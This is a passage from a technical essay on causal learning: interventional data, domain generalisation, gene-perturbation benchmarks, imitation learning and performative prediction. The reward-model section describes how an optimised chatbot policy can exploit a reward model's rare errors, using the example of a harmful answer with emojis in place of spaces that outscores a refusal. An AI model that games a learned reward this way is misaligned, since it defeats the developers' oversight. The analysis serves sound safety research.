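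For these tests, they estimated the algorithm's two thresholds from the target samples, so the theorem's guarantee need not hold for them.

### What interventional samples add

Interventional samples can answer questions that no number of observational samples can, such as which of two variables causes the other. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) studies two normally distributed variables with a linear relationship and no hidden common cause. The learner starts with probabilities for three possibilities: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or they are unrelated. With observational data alone, the final probabilities of the two causal directions depend on the starting assumptions, as they did for farms A and B. Once the learner also has data from setting one of the variables, the probability of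 a wrong answer shrinks roughly like e^(−ND), where N is the total number of samples and D depends on the mix of observational and interventional samples.

In one of their examples, the experimenter sets the variable that is the cause. The table uses their values of D and the leading term e^(−ND) to estimate how many samples are needed to reduce the probability of a wrong answer to 0.1%.

| Observational share | D | Total samples | Observational | Interventional |
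|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 23 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 99 | 89 | 10 |

Nearly 90 extra observational samples replace only about two interventional ones. Observational samples are more useful when the intervention is smaller than the variable's natural variation and the effect is of medium strength, because they then help the learner estimate the strength of the relationship.

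If the experimenter sets the effect instead, the cause doesn't respond. The same thing happens if the variables are unrelated, so the experimenter needs both kinds of data. Observational data show that the variables are related, and interventional data show which one is the cause.

Interventional samples also correct the size of an effect. On the original farm, the best slope for predicting the observational data is 2, which has an excess interventional risk of 1 however many records the farmer has. Suppose an inspector sets the doses on m fields at random. Least squares on those fields alone has an average excess risk of 2/(m − 2), so four fields do as well as unlimited records, and 22 fields reduce the excess to 0.1.

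Pooling the data removes most of this benefit. If a share β of all samples comes from the lottery, least squares on the pooled data converges to a slope of 2 − β. With 10,000 records and 100 lottery fields, the slope is about 1.99 and the excess risk is about 0.98, compared with an average excess risk of 0.02 for least squares on the 100 lottery fields alone.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained neural networks to predict two yes-or-no variables, A and B, from points in a plane. B always equals A in the observational data, but a coin flip sets B in the interventional data. B is easier to predict from the points, so networks use it to predict A. Networks trained the ordinary way on 39,600 observational and 400 interventional samples predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational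 data but only 58.6% on interventional data. The paper also proves that, in a linear version of the problem, ordinary training keeps some weight on B as long as any of the training data are observational.

The RepLIn method uses the fact that intervening on B makes B independent of A. It trains a separate internal representation for each variable and penalises statistical dependence between the two, but only on the interventional samples. Another penalty keeps each representation informative about its own variable. The table shows the accuracy of predicting A after interventions. In the resampled versions, interventional and observational samples have equal weight in training.

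| Interventional share | Ordinary training | Ordinary, resampled | Best of six other robust methods | RepLIn, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |

For the linear version, Sreekumar and Boddeti derive a share of interventional data sufficient for the solution without B to have the lowest training error under the independence condition. The share is one third when all variables have the same variance and all effects have strength 1, though less may be enough.

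On photographs of faces and online comments, RepLIn also lost less accuracy under intervention than ordinary training with resampling. The experimenters created the causal relationship in both datasets by choosing which examples to include, so these weren't interventions on real people or conversations. In a simulated system with five variables, RepLIn raised the accuracy for one variable from about 80% to 95% when half of the data were interventional, but it did no better than resampling when the share was 10% or less.

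Using RepLIn requires knowing which samples are interventional, which variable the experimenter set and what normally causes that variable. If the experimenter influences the variable without fully controlling it, the variable still depends partly on its normal causes, so the independence that RepLIn's penalty enforces holds only approximately.

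## What do tests on real data show?

A fair test of interventional error needs outcomes recorded after someone set the inputs, or a system understood well enough to calculate those outcomes. It also needs the same models' ordinary test error and a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average. Few real datasets allow such a test. Many studies instead train a model on one group of people or in one place and test it on another, without anyone setting the inputs. People in another state may differ in age, income and access to healthcare, and the mechanism behind the outcome may differ too, whereas an intervention on the inputs would leave that mechanism unchanged.

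### Causal features in new domains

In the skin cancer example, a model that used only the direct causes kept the same risk when conditions changed. Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) tested whether this advantage appears in ordinary tabular data, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has training domains and a new domain, which in the diabetes task, for example, are racial groups.

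They sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. They called it arguably causal if the effect is only plausible or could run in both directions. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four were causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Another 13, such as obesity and exercise, were arguably causal. Six were probably effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

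For each set of features, they tuned tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for changing domains, then kept the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, as most developers would.

In all 16 tasks, the model trained on every feature was more accurate than the one trained only on causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Its accuracy also dropped no more than the causal model's when moving to the new domain. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation did about as well as ordinary models trained on the causal features. The differences in accuracy varied a lot by task. On diabetes, all the models lost four to five percentage points in the new domain, where even a constant guess was within about a point of the best model. On income,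 the spread was roughly 20 points.

These results support using every feature to predict outcomes in a new population that nobody has manipulated, but they don't show that the same model can predict the effect of an action. High blood pressure helps predict diabetes in any group, so a model that uses it may lower a patient's predicted risk after a blood pressure tablet, although the tablet doesn't cure diabetes. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that the causes have the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large. In their own simulations, the causal features predicted best only after a strong shift.

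Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. They looked at three tasks in which the causal features did especially badly, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how each feature's relationship with the target differs between domains. The features whose relationship with the target changed most included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the public health insurance task. For many of the non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed.

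They conclude that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were hidden confounders. A true cause can also look unstable on its own when another cause shifts, as X₁ did in the skin cancer example. They also ran a simulation in which the causal model did better when the non-causal features' relationship with the target changed sign, and worse when it stayed the same. The simulation illustrates when causal features help, but it isn't evidence that such reversals are common, because the experimenters chose the reversal.

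The reply therefore explains the original result without overturning it. In these datasets, the non-causal features were stable enough to be useful, and the recorded causes were incomplete or unstable. Kostin and colleagues give a similar explanation of why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The source data usually don't determine which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly in the new setting.

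Dropping features can also help without any intervention, because each unnecessary feature adds estimation error when data are limited. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) studies the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. A model with unlimited data gains nothing by dropping the remaining features. But for least squares with 1,000 records, noise variance 1 and 50 useful features out of 200, the paper's formula gives an excess risk of 0.25 with all 200 features and 0.05 with only the useful 50.

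The tests used 3,450 simulated tasks with 1,000 records and 40 to 1,000 features each. Knowing the true boundary reduced the median prediction error by 35% for ridge regression and 12% for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, but by only 2% for the lasso, which already drops features. Estimating the boundary from data worked much less well. One standard algorithm finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features. At every feature count, TabPFN did better with an estimated boundary than with all the features in at most 39% of tasks.

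The training and test data in this study came from the same causal system, so the gains come from a smaller sampling gap. Restricting a model's inputs to the Markov boundary does not protect it against interventions. In the skin cancer example, the boundary contains all four inputs, and the model that used all four did worse than the model that used only the two causes once the shift was large.

### Machines with known causes

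*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two devices built to test methods against real interventions. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is the light tunnel that Kostin and colleagues used, in which a coloured lamp shines through two rotating polarisers onto light sensors. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41. The builders know most of the causal links from physics and checked them with randomised experiments. Some confounding remains because outside air pressure affects all the barometers.

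One test used linear regressions to predict the first light sensor's reading from more and more of the other variables. It then measured their error under changes to the lamp, the sensor settings or the angle of a polariser. The models with extra, non-causal inputs had a lower error than the lamp-only model on data like the training data, but a higher error wherever an intervention affected those inputs. For example, a second sensor's reading helps predict the first's because both respond to the same lamp, but not after someone changes the second sensor's settings.

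The model that used only the lamp's three colour settings, which cause the reading, was the most stable. The baseline predicted the average reading from the training data, and its error changed only in settings where the experimenters changed the lamp.

Neural networks were also fragile. One network estimated the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from the pressure curve that follows a short burst from the intake fan. A small change in how the barometer averages its measurements made the network fail.

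Bai used both devices to test pretrained forecasters. The computer had changed each control at random over time, so a regression on all the data gives the true effect. But within a short window, two controls often drift together by chance, which confounds their effects. In the wind tunnel, the treatment was the load on the intake fan, the confounder was the load on the exhaust fan and the outcome was the air pressure.

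| System | True effect of one unit | Forecasters' response, as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel, intake fan | 16.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Wind tunnel, fans' roles swapped | −20.1 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Light tunnel, red light | 1.87 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

In Bai's simulations, the same kind of forecaster reacted too strongly when the past data were confounded. On the real devices, the forecasters reacted too weakly, and their response barely depended on how strongly the two controls had drifted together. That stability isn't evidence that they learned the controls' causal effects, because a forecaster that ignores the control also responds the same way with and without confounding.

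Both devices are much simpler than a hospital or an economy. Gamella and colleagues describe them as a sanity check, so a failure on them is more informative than a success.

### Switching genes up and down

Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and then measure thousands of other genes in each cell. Nobody can test every gene and every pair of genes, so a model that predicted the results would be useful. Several teams have trained large neural networks, called single-cell foundation models, on measurements from millions of cells, and some of these teams claim that their models can predict the effects of such changes.

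Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. The first test used data from experiments that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of raising the activity of the other 62 pairs.

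The main baseline uses no data on pairs and adds the two single effects. If raising gene A adds 1 to the logarithm of another gene's activity and raising gene B adds 0.5, the baseline predicts 1.5 for the pair. All seven models had substantially higher error than this baseline.

Adding the effects of two perturbations can't predict interactions, where the pair's effect differs from the sum. The experimenters found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible cases. None of the models identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from the untreated cells. For most genes, the predictions of several models hardly varied with the perturbation.

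In the second test, models predicted the effects of single-gene perturbations that were absent from training. No deep learning model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average over the training perturbations.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then used the foundation models' internal descriptions of genes in the linear model. This beat the average but didn't consistently beat the linear model built from the training data alone. A linear model whose description of the perturbations came from a separate set of perturbation experiments consistently performed best. Extensive pretraining on ordinary cells therefore added little, while data from earlier interventions helped. The comparison covers four datasets. It isn't a clean test of purely observational learning, because every model had also trained on some perturbations.

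Other benchmarks reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reported that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models.

A model can also look good because of how the benchmark measures error. According to *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models it tested could approximate a cell's overall gene activity after a perturbation, but their predictions of the change correlated only modestly with the real change. Overall activity is much easier to predict because most of it stays the same. Suppose activity has variance 1 across genes and a perturbation adds independent changes with variance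 0.01. Predicting no change then gives a correlation of 0.995 with the activity after the perturbation, although the prediction contains no information about the effect.

Another problem listed in *AmbiModBench* (2026) is that reusing the same untreated cells inflates scores. If a benchmark subtracts the same control average from both the prediction and the real result, any error in that average appears in both and makes them look more alike.

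*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets with 86 to 2,393 perturbations each. One common score, precision, is the share of the genes a model predicts to change most that are among those that do. When the number of genes considered rose from 50 to the largest cut-off, a different method ranked best by precision in 86.7% of evaluations. For the other scores, the best method changed in at most a third of evaluations.

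They traced the instability to a statistical mistake. Many methods predict one average profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies that profile many times to match the number of real cells. The significance test treats the copies as independent evidence. By their calculation, comparing 100 copies with 100 control cells multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. As a result, 67.1% of the predicted gene changes counted as significant, including some tiny ones.

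When the comparison was limited to small numbers of genes, where the mistake matters less, a random forest that used a database of known gene functions did best overall, ahead of both the linear models and the more complex ones. The review article *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that some recent benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better, and that "the jury is still out".

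### Observational estimates and randomised trials

Researchers can check an observational estimate of a treatment's effect directly against a randomised trial of the same treatment. The economist Robert LaLonde did this for a US job-training programme in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He compared the trainees with people from national surveys instead of the trial's control group, and found that standard statistical adjustments often failed to recover the trial's result.

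In the part of the data that the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later analysed, the trainees earned about $1,800 a year more than the control group. But they earned about $8,500 less than respondents to one national survey and $15,200 less than respondents to another, because the survey respondents were much better off to begin with. A larger survey sample would have reduced the random error in these comparisons but not the bias.

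Observational estimates can also come close to trial results. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results, and 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate most closely. They hadn't planned that split in advance, so the 0.93 is weaker evidence.

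### Did test error rank the models correctly?

Few of these studies report both observational and interventional error for several models. In the light tunnel, ranking models by ordinary test error gave the wrong order wherever an intervention affected the non-causal inputs. The ranking was also reversed for the coloured digits, where the networks that relied on hue had higher test accuracy. In some cases in Janzing's optical device and wine data, the penalty with the lowest held-out error wasn't the best for estimating causal effects.

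Bai found another reversal on DoTime, a set of 12,150 simulated forecasting problems. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the outcomes more accurately than any other method without access to the true system. But they got the direction of an intervention's effect right in 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a plain regression that ignored confounding.

In the 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt, the model that used all the features ranked first in both the training domains and the new one. This is the clearest case of agreement between training and new domains, but nobody intervened in those tasks, so they aren't evidence about interventional error.

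We can't calculate from these results how often test error picks the right model. The light tunnel experimenters chose which inputs to change, and they could have chosen interventions that never affected the non-causal inputs. The main gene comparison measured errors only after perturbations, so it has no observational ranking to compare with. The trial comparisons check estimates of average effects and don't rank predictors by error on held-out records.

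## What if acting on the model's predictions is itself the intervention?

An inspector who assigns fertiliser by lottery ignores the farmer's predictions, but people often act on a model's output or let the model act. A developer fits a model to records of one policy, then uses it to choose or train a new policy. The new policy leads to situations that the records hardly cover. When the developer optimises against the model, the shift is worse than an ordinary covariate shift, because optimisation favours inputs whose value the model overestimates.

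### Reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system is trained to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers fit a reward model to human judgements and train the policy to score well on it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model with a small error on its training distribution leads to a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

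Suppose a user asks a chatbot for something dangerous and there are three possible replies. Refusing has a true reward of 1. A harmful answer in plain English has a reward of 0, and so does the same answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. In the training data, 90% of replies are refusals, 9.9% are plain harmful answers and 0.1% are emoji answers. The reward model scores refusals and plain harmful answers correctly but gives the emoji answer 1.1.

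The model's expected error on the training distribution is only 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1. It gives that answer 1,000 times as often as it appears in the training data, which raises the expected error by a factor of 1,000, the most that the density-ratio bound allows.

A smaller error would have prevented this. The emoji answer can only score as high as the refusal if the two scores move towards each other by a total of 1. Raising the emoji answer's score by 1 adds the least expected error, 0.001. Any reward model with an expected error below 0.001 therefore leads to a policy that refuses.

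Fluri and colleagues prove this in general. If every action in every state has a positive probability in the training data, there is an error ε small enough to keep the regret below any chosen level L. In Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, the sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability of any state and action) × L

where R is the true reward, J is a policy's total reward over time and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. For a single reply, the terms with γ, J and R reduce to 1/√2, so the condition for L = 1 is an error below 0.0007. The exact threshold in the example is 0.001, and the paper proves that the bound is never too strict by more than a factor of √2.

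The required error depends on the smallest probability, and a language model has so many possible replies that some must be extremely rare, which makes the required error too small to reach. For a fixed error ε, the paper proves the opposite result: if a policy has a regret of at least L, and its actions have a total probability below ε in the training data, then that policy can be optimal under a reward model with an error of at most ε.

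Better data may not help either. Suppose at least 100 harmful policies have no replies in common. Under any training distribution, the replies of at least one of these policies have a total probability of 1% or less, so no distribution is safe for an error of 1%.

These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model can pass the test, not that training will produce one. With 1,000 labelled replies, there is a 37% chance that none is an emoji answer. The score then depends on how the reward model generalises from other replies, which it may well do correctly.

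### Does a penalty for moving away from the starting model help?

Training from human feedback usually includes a safeguard. People compare pairs of answers from a reference model, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The developer then trains the policy to maximise the learned reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to

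(its probability under the reference model) × e^(learned reward / λ)

Suppose the reference model gives the three replies as often as they occur in the training data. The table shows the score the emoji answer needs for the policy to give it as often as a refusal.

| Penalty λ | Refusals if the reward model is exact | Score at which emoji answers are as common as refusals | Expected error of that reward model |
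|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 1.7 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 96.1% | 7.8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 69 | 0.069 |

A stronger penalty lets the policy tolerate a larger error, but it also reduces the benefit of training. At λ = 10, the policy can tolerate an error of almost 7%, while even a perfect reward model raises the share of refusals only from 90% to 90.9%.

The paper's general results follow the same pattern. If the reference model is not already the best policy under the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that training improves on it. But for any fixed error and penalty, training can still produce a policy with high regret if the data contain the worst policy's actions rarely enough.

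The problem is worse if we measure the reward model by how well it predicts people's choices. Only 0.2% of the pairs contain an emoji answer, so the average error in the predicted choice probabilities is at most 0.002, however high the score. By this measure, even the reward model with a score of 69 looks accurate. The usual training loss does penalise such a score, but only if someone has judged a pair with an emoji answer. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the training data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference model gives rarely enough. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

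### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning avoids reward models by training a policy, the imitator, to copy an expert's demonstrations. The error on the expert's data is the difference between the imitator's actions and the expert's in the situations the expert reached, summed over the H steps of a task. The deployment error is how much worse the imitator performs than the expert when it carries out the task itself. Each of its actions then affects the next situation, so a small mistake can lead it somewhere the expert never went.

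Suppose a policy chooses from a finite list of actions and can earn one point per step. At each step, it has a 0.1% chance of departing from what the expert would do, and after its first mistake it earns nothing. On average, it loses about 5 points over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. This is the well-known quadratic growth of error in imitation learning.

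Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the growth can be much milder. They train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss in total reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.014, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. The loss grows linearly with H if every step can earn a point, because R then equals H. It also grows if the policy has separate parameters for every step, because the class is then larger.

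The proof uses the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at some point in a task. Both take the same actions until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's data are therefore enough to estimate it, and a departure lowers the total reward by at most R.

In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong growth in similar tasks when the policy class could not represent the expert. The paper suggests that misspecification, more than limited data, makes errors grow with task length.

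### When small errors grow exponentially

The argument about the first departure fails for continuous actions such as steering angles, because an imitator almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. The result then depends on whether small differences grow or shrink.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look easy to control. In their examples, the system and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts. The learner has only the demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. With n demonstrations,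 a learner can then reach an error of order ε_n on the expert's data, where ε_n shrinks as n grows. But for every such learner there is a system on which its deployment error is at least of order

1.05^H × ε_n

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems with the same demonstrations, like farms A and B. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the numbers are as follows. Let d be a sideways deviation from the expert's path, and suppose that the imitator copies everything in the demonstrations and responds to a deviation with a correction of a × d. One step later, the deviation is

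(1.5 + a) × d in system 1
(−0.875 + a) × d in system 2

The expert for system 1 uses a = −1.5 and the expert for system 2 uses a = 0.875, so each removes a deviation in one step. But the demonstrations contain no sideways deviations where the two systems differ, so they do not determine which correction is right. Deviations shrink in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.3125, deviations grow by about 19% per step in both systems, and a deviation of 0.001 reaches 0.97 after 40 steps.

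The learner first deviates slightly in another part of the task, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would not imitate the expert.

In simulations of such a system, error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while performance in deployment got worse. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy.

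If the system can be unstable when nobody acts, the factor becomes 2^H. The result then holds for every learner that has only the expert's demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses, provided the state has enough dimensions.

Rounding actions to a finite list makes exact matches possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies how to control the rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also grow exponentially.

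### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics, action chunking and exploratory data collection, avoid the exponential growth. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between.

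Chunking helps if disturbances fade when the policy does not react to them. Suppose each new decision can multiply a deviation by up to 5, and the system shrinks deviations by 25% per step. With a new decision at every step, a deviation can grow by a factor of 3.75 each time. With chunks of six actions, the factor is at most 5 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.89 per chunk, so deviations shrink. In the paper's theorem, the necessary chunk length depends only logarithmically on the properties of the system and policy. Above that length, the deployment error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not give this guarantee.

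If disturbances grow when nobody reacts, chunking can do harm, as it did in the paper's simulation of a running robot. The alternative is to change the demonstrations by adding random noise to the executed actions while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the data include the expert's corrections. In the example with two systems, these corrections would reveal a. If half of the demonstrations are noisy, the system and policies are smooth, and the expert can stabilise the system, then the deployment error is at most of order H times the error on the combined data. The other half should be noise-free, because noise also moves the average path away from the one the imitator has to follow.

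Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth in error without adding noise to the demonstrations if the expert's own states are sufficiently spread out.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether stability explains why chunking works in practice. In twelve simulated robot tasks, Goyal (2026, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*) added a small error to one action and followed the result for 24 steps without correction. At most 5.5% of the states in any dataset were clearly stable. The error clearly grew in 3% to 31% of states, and in the rest it changed too little, or too uncertainly, to classify. Over the first eight steps, it clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, because the growth mostly happens early and then levels off. Letting the policy react at every step rarely made a growing error shrink.

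Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an older observation. For a family of smooth systems, they prove that chunks of k actions and a delay of k steps both reduce the worst-case growth from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still too large for a useful guarantee. They attribute the gain to the older observation, which errors have had less time to affect. The table shows success rates on two of their benchmarks.

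| Benchmark | New action at every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang (precise insertion) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Tool Hang, a fixed delay provides only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to averaging, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several past observations.

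### Predictions that change the outcome

A published forecast can change what it forecasts. If a navigation app predicts a long delay on a road, some drivers take another route and the delay becomes shorter. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a framework for cases like this, where the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. A common response is to retrain the model on new data each time the distribution changes. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from using it returns the same model.

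Suppose the average delay is 30 − 0.5θ minutes when the app predicts θ minutes. If the first prediction is 30, repeated retraining changes it to 15, then 22.5, then 18.75, and it eventually settles at 20, where it is correct. If drivers respond more strongly and the delay is 30 − 1.2θ, a prediction of about 13.6 minutes would be correct, but retraining from any other prediction moves further away from it. For example, a prediction of 15 leads to 12, then 15.6, then 11.3. Each new model matches the average delay in the latest data but is wrong once the app publishes its prediction.

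*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition. Let ε now be the sensitivity, which limits how far the data distribution moves for a given change in the model's parameters. Let γ measure how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and let β limit how fast its gradient changes. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

In the road example with squared loss, γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 for the mild response and 1.2 for the strong one. If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to.

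Smaller updates can help the predictions converge. If the app moves only halfway from its old prediction to the newly observed average, its predictions under the strong response go from 15 to 13.5 to 13.65 and eventually settle near 13.6.

A stable model may not exist, in which case no update rule can reach one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that data often respond abruptly to predictions, because people act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose drivers avoid a road only if the app predicts a delay of more than 20 minutes, and the delay is 10 minutes if they avoid it and 30 if they don't. Retraining then alternates between predicting 10 and 30 forever. A constant prediction of 20 has the lowest possible error, but it is always 10 minutes too low.

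A stable model, if one exists, does not necessarily have the lowest error once its predictions are published. If the prediction also affects how much the delay varies from day to day, a slightly biased prediction may make traffic more regular and lower the average error.

### Coverage, stability and limits on movement

Covering the new behaviour with training data is much harder for reward models than for imitation. Optimisation can find an overrated reply anywhere, so the guarantee depends on the reply that is rarest in the training data. An imitator's errors enter the system only through its actions, and Zhang and colleagues show that random noise in the expert's actions explores most strongly the directions in which such errors grow fastest, so the noisy demonstrations don't need to cover every state. The developer can also ask the expert what to do in the situations that the imitator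 reaches, but the expert must then be available during training.

Stability is a property of the system, and demonstrations alone may not reveal it. Engineers can sometimes build it in. For example, many robot arms have a fast low-level controller that moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs, which makes disturbances fade. A reward model has no equivalent, because nothing in the environment pulls an optimised policy back towards the replies that people have judged.

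The remaining option is to limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour that produced the data. The hospital's covariance argument works here too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error on the reference model's replies, and let χ² be the average of (r − 1)² over those replies, where r is how many times as often the new policy gives a reply. Then

true improvement ≥ learned improvement − σ√χ²

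In the chatbot example, σ is 0.035. A policy that raises the share of refusals from 90% to 95% by replacing plain harmful answers has a √χ² of 0.17. Its learned reward rises by 0.050, so its true reward rises by at least 0.050 − 0.035 × 0.17 = 0.044. The policy that always gives the emoji answer has a √χ² of 31.6. Its learned reward rises by 0.20, but the bound allows its true reward to fall by 0.90, and it does fall by that much.

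*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a χ² penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action improves the true reward. In its experiments, this penalty often led to a higher true reward than a KL penalty did and was less sensitive to the choice of λ.

A KL penalty is weaker because a policy can make a rare event far more common with only a small increase in KL divergence. Suppose that one reply in 100 million has a learned reward that is too high by 10,000. A policy that gives such replies 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.13 from the reference model, but its learned reward rises by 100. The true reward hardly changes, because the other 99% of replies are the same as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the learned reward can rise without limit in this way if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning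 that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. With light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high true reward. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

A developer can also limit movement by stopping the optimisation early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward improved the true reward up to a point and then reduced it. The paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline and gives bounds on the regret.

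## What if the model is trained on interventions themselves?

A model that learned directly from the results of interventions would have no causal gap. Real interventions are costly, so developers rarely have more than a few interventional samples from the system they care about. A simulator can produce as many as they like. Causal foundation models are neural networks trained on very many simulated systems to predict, for each system, what an intervention would do given only observational data.

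### How a causal foundation model learns

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes the method that these models share. The developer first writes a prior, a program that generates random structural causal models. Each training step then has four parts.

1. Draw a causal model from the prior.
2. Run it without interference to produce a dataset D of characteristics x, treatments t and outcomes y.
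3. Intervene in the same causal model to compute the true answer, such as μ_t(x), the average outcome for cases with characteristics x if somebody sets the treatment to t.
4. Give the network D, x and t, and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to μ_t(x).

The training objective is to minimise the average of

−log q(μ_t(x) | x, t, D)

over causal models, datasets and cases, where q is the network's predicted distribution for the answer. The input is always observational, and interventions supply only the answers. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user enters a new dataset, and the network returns a distribution for the effect in a single pass.

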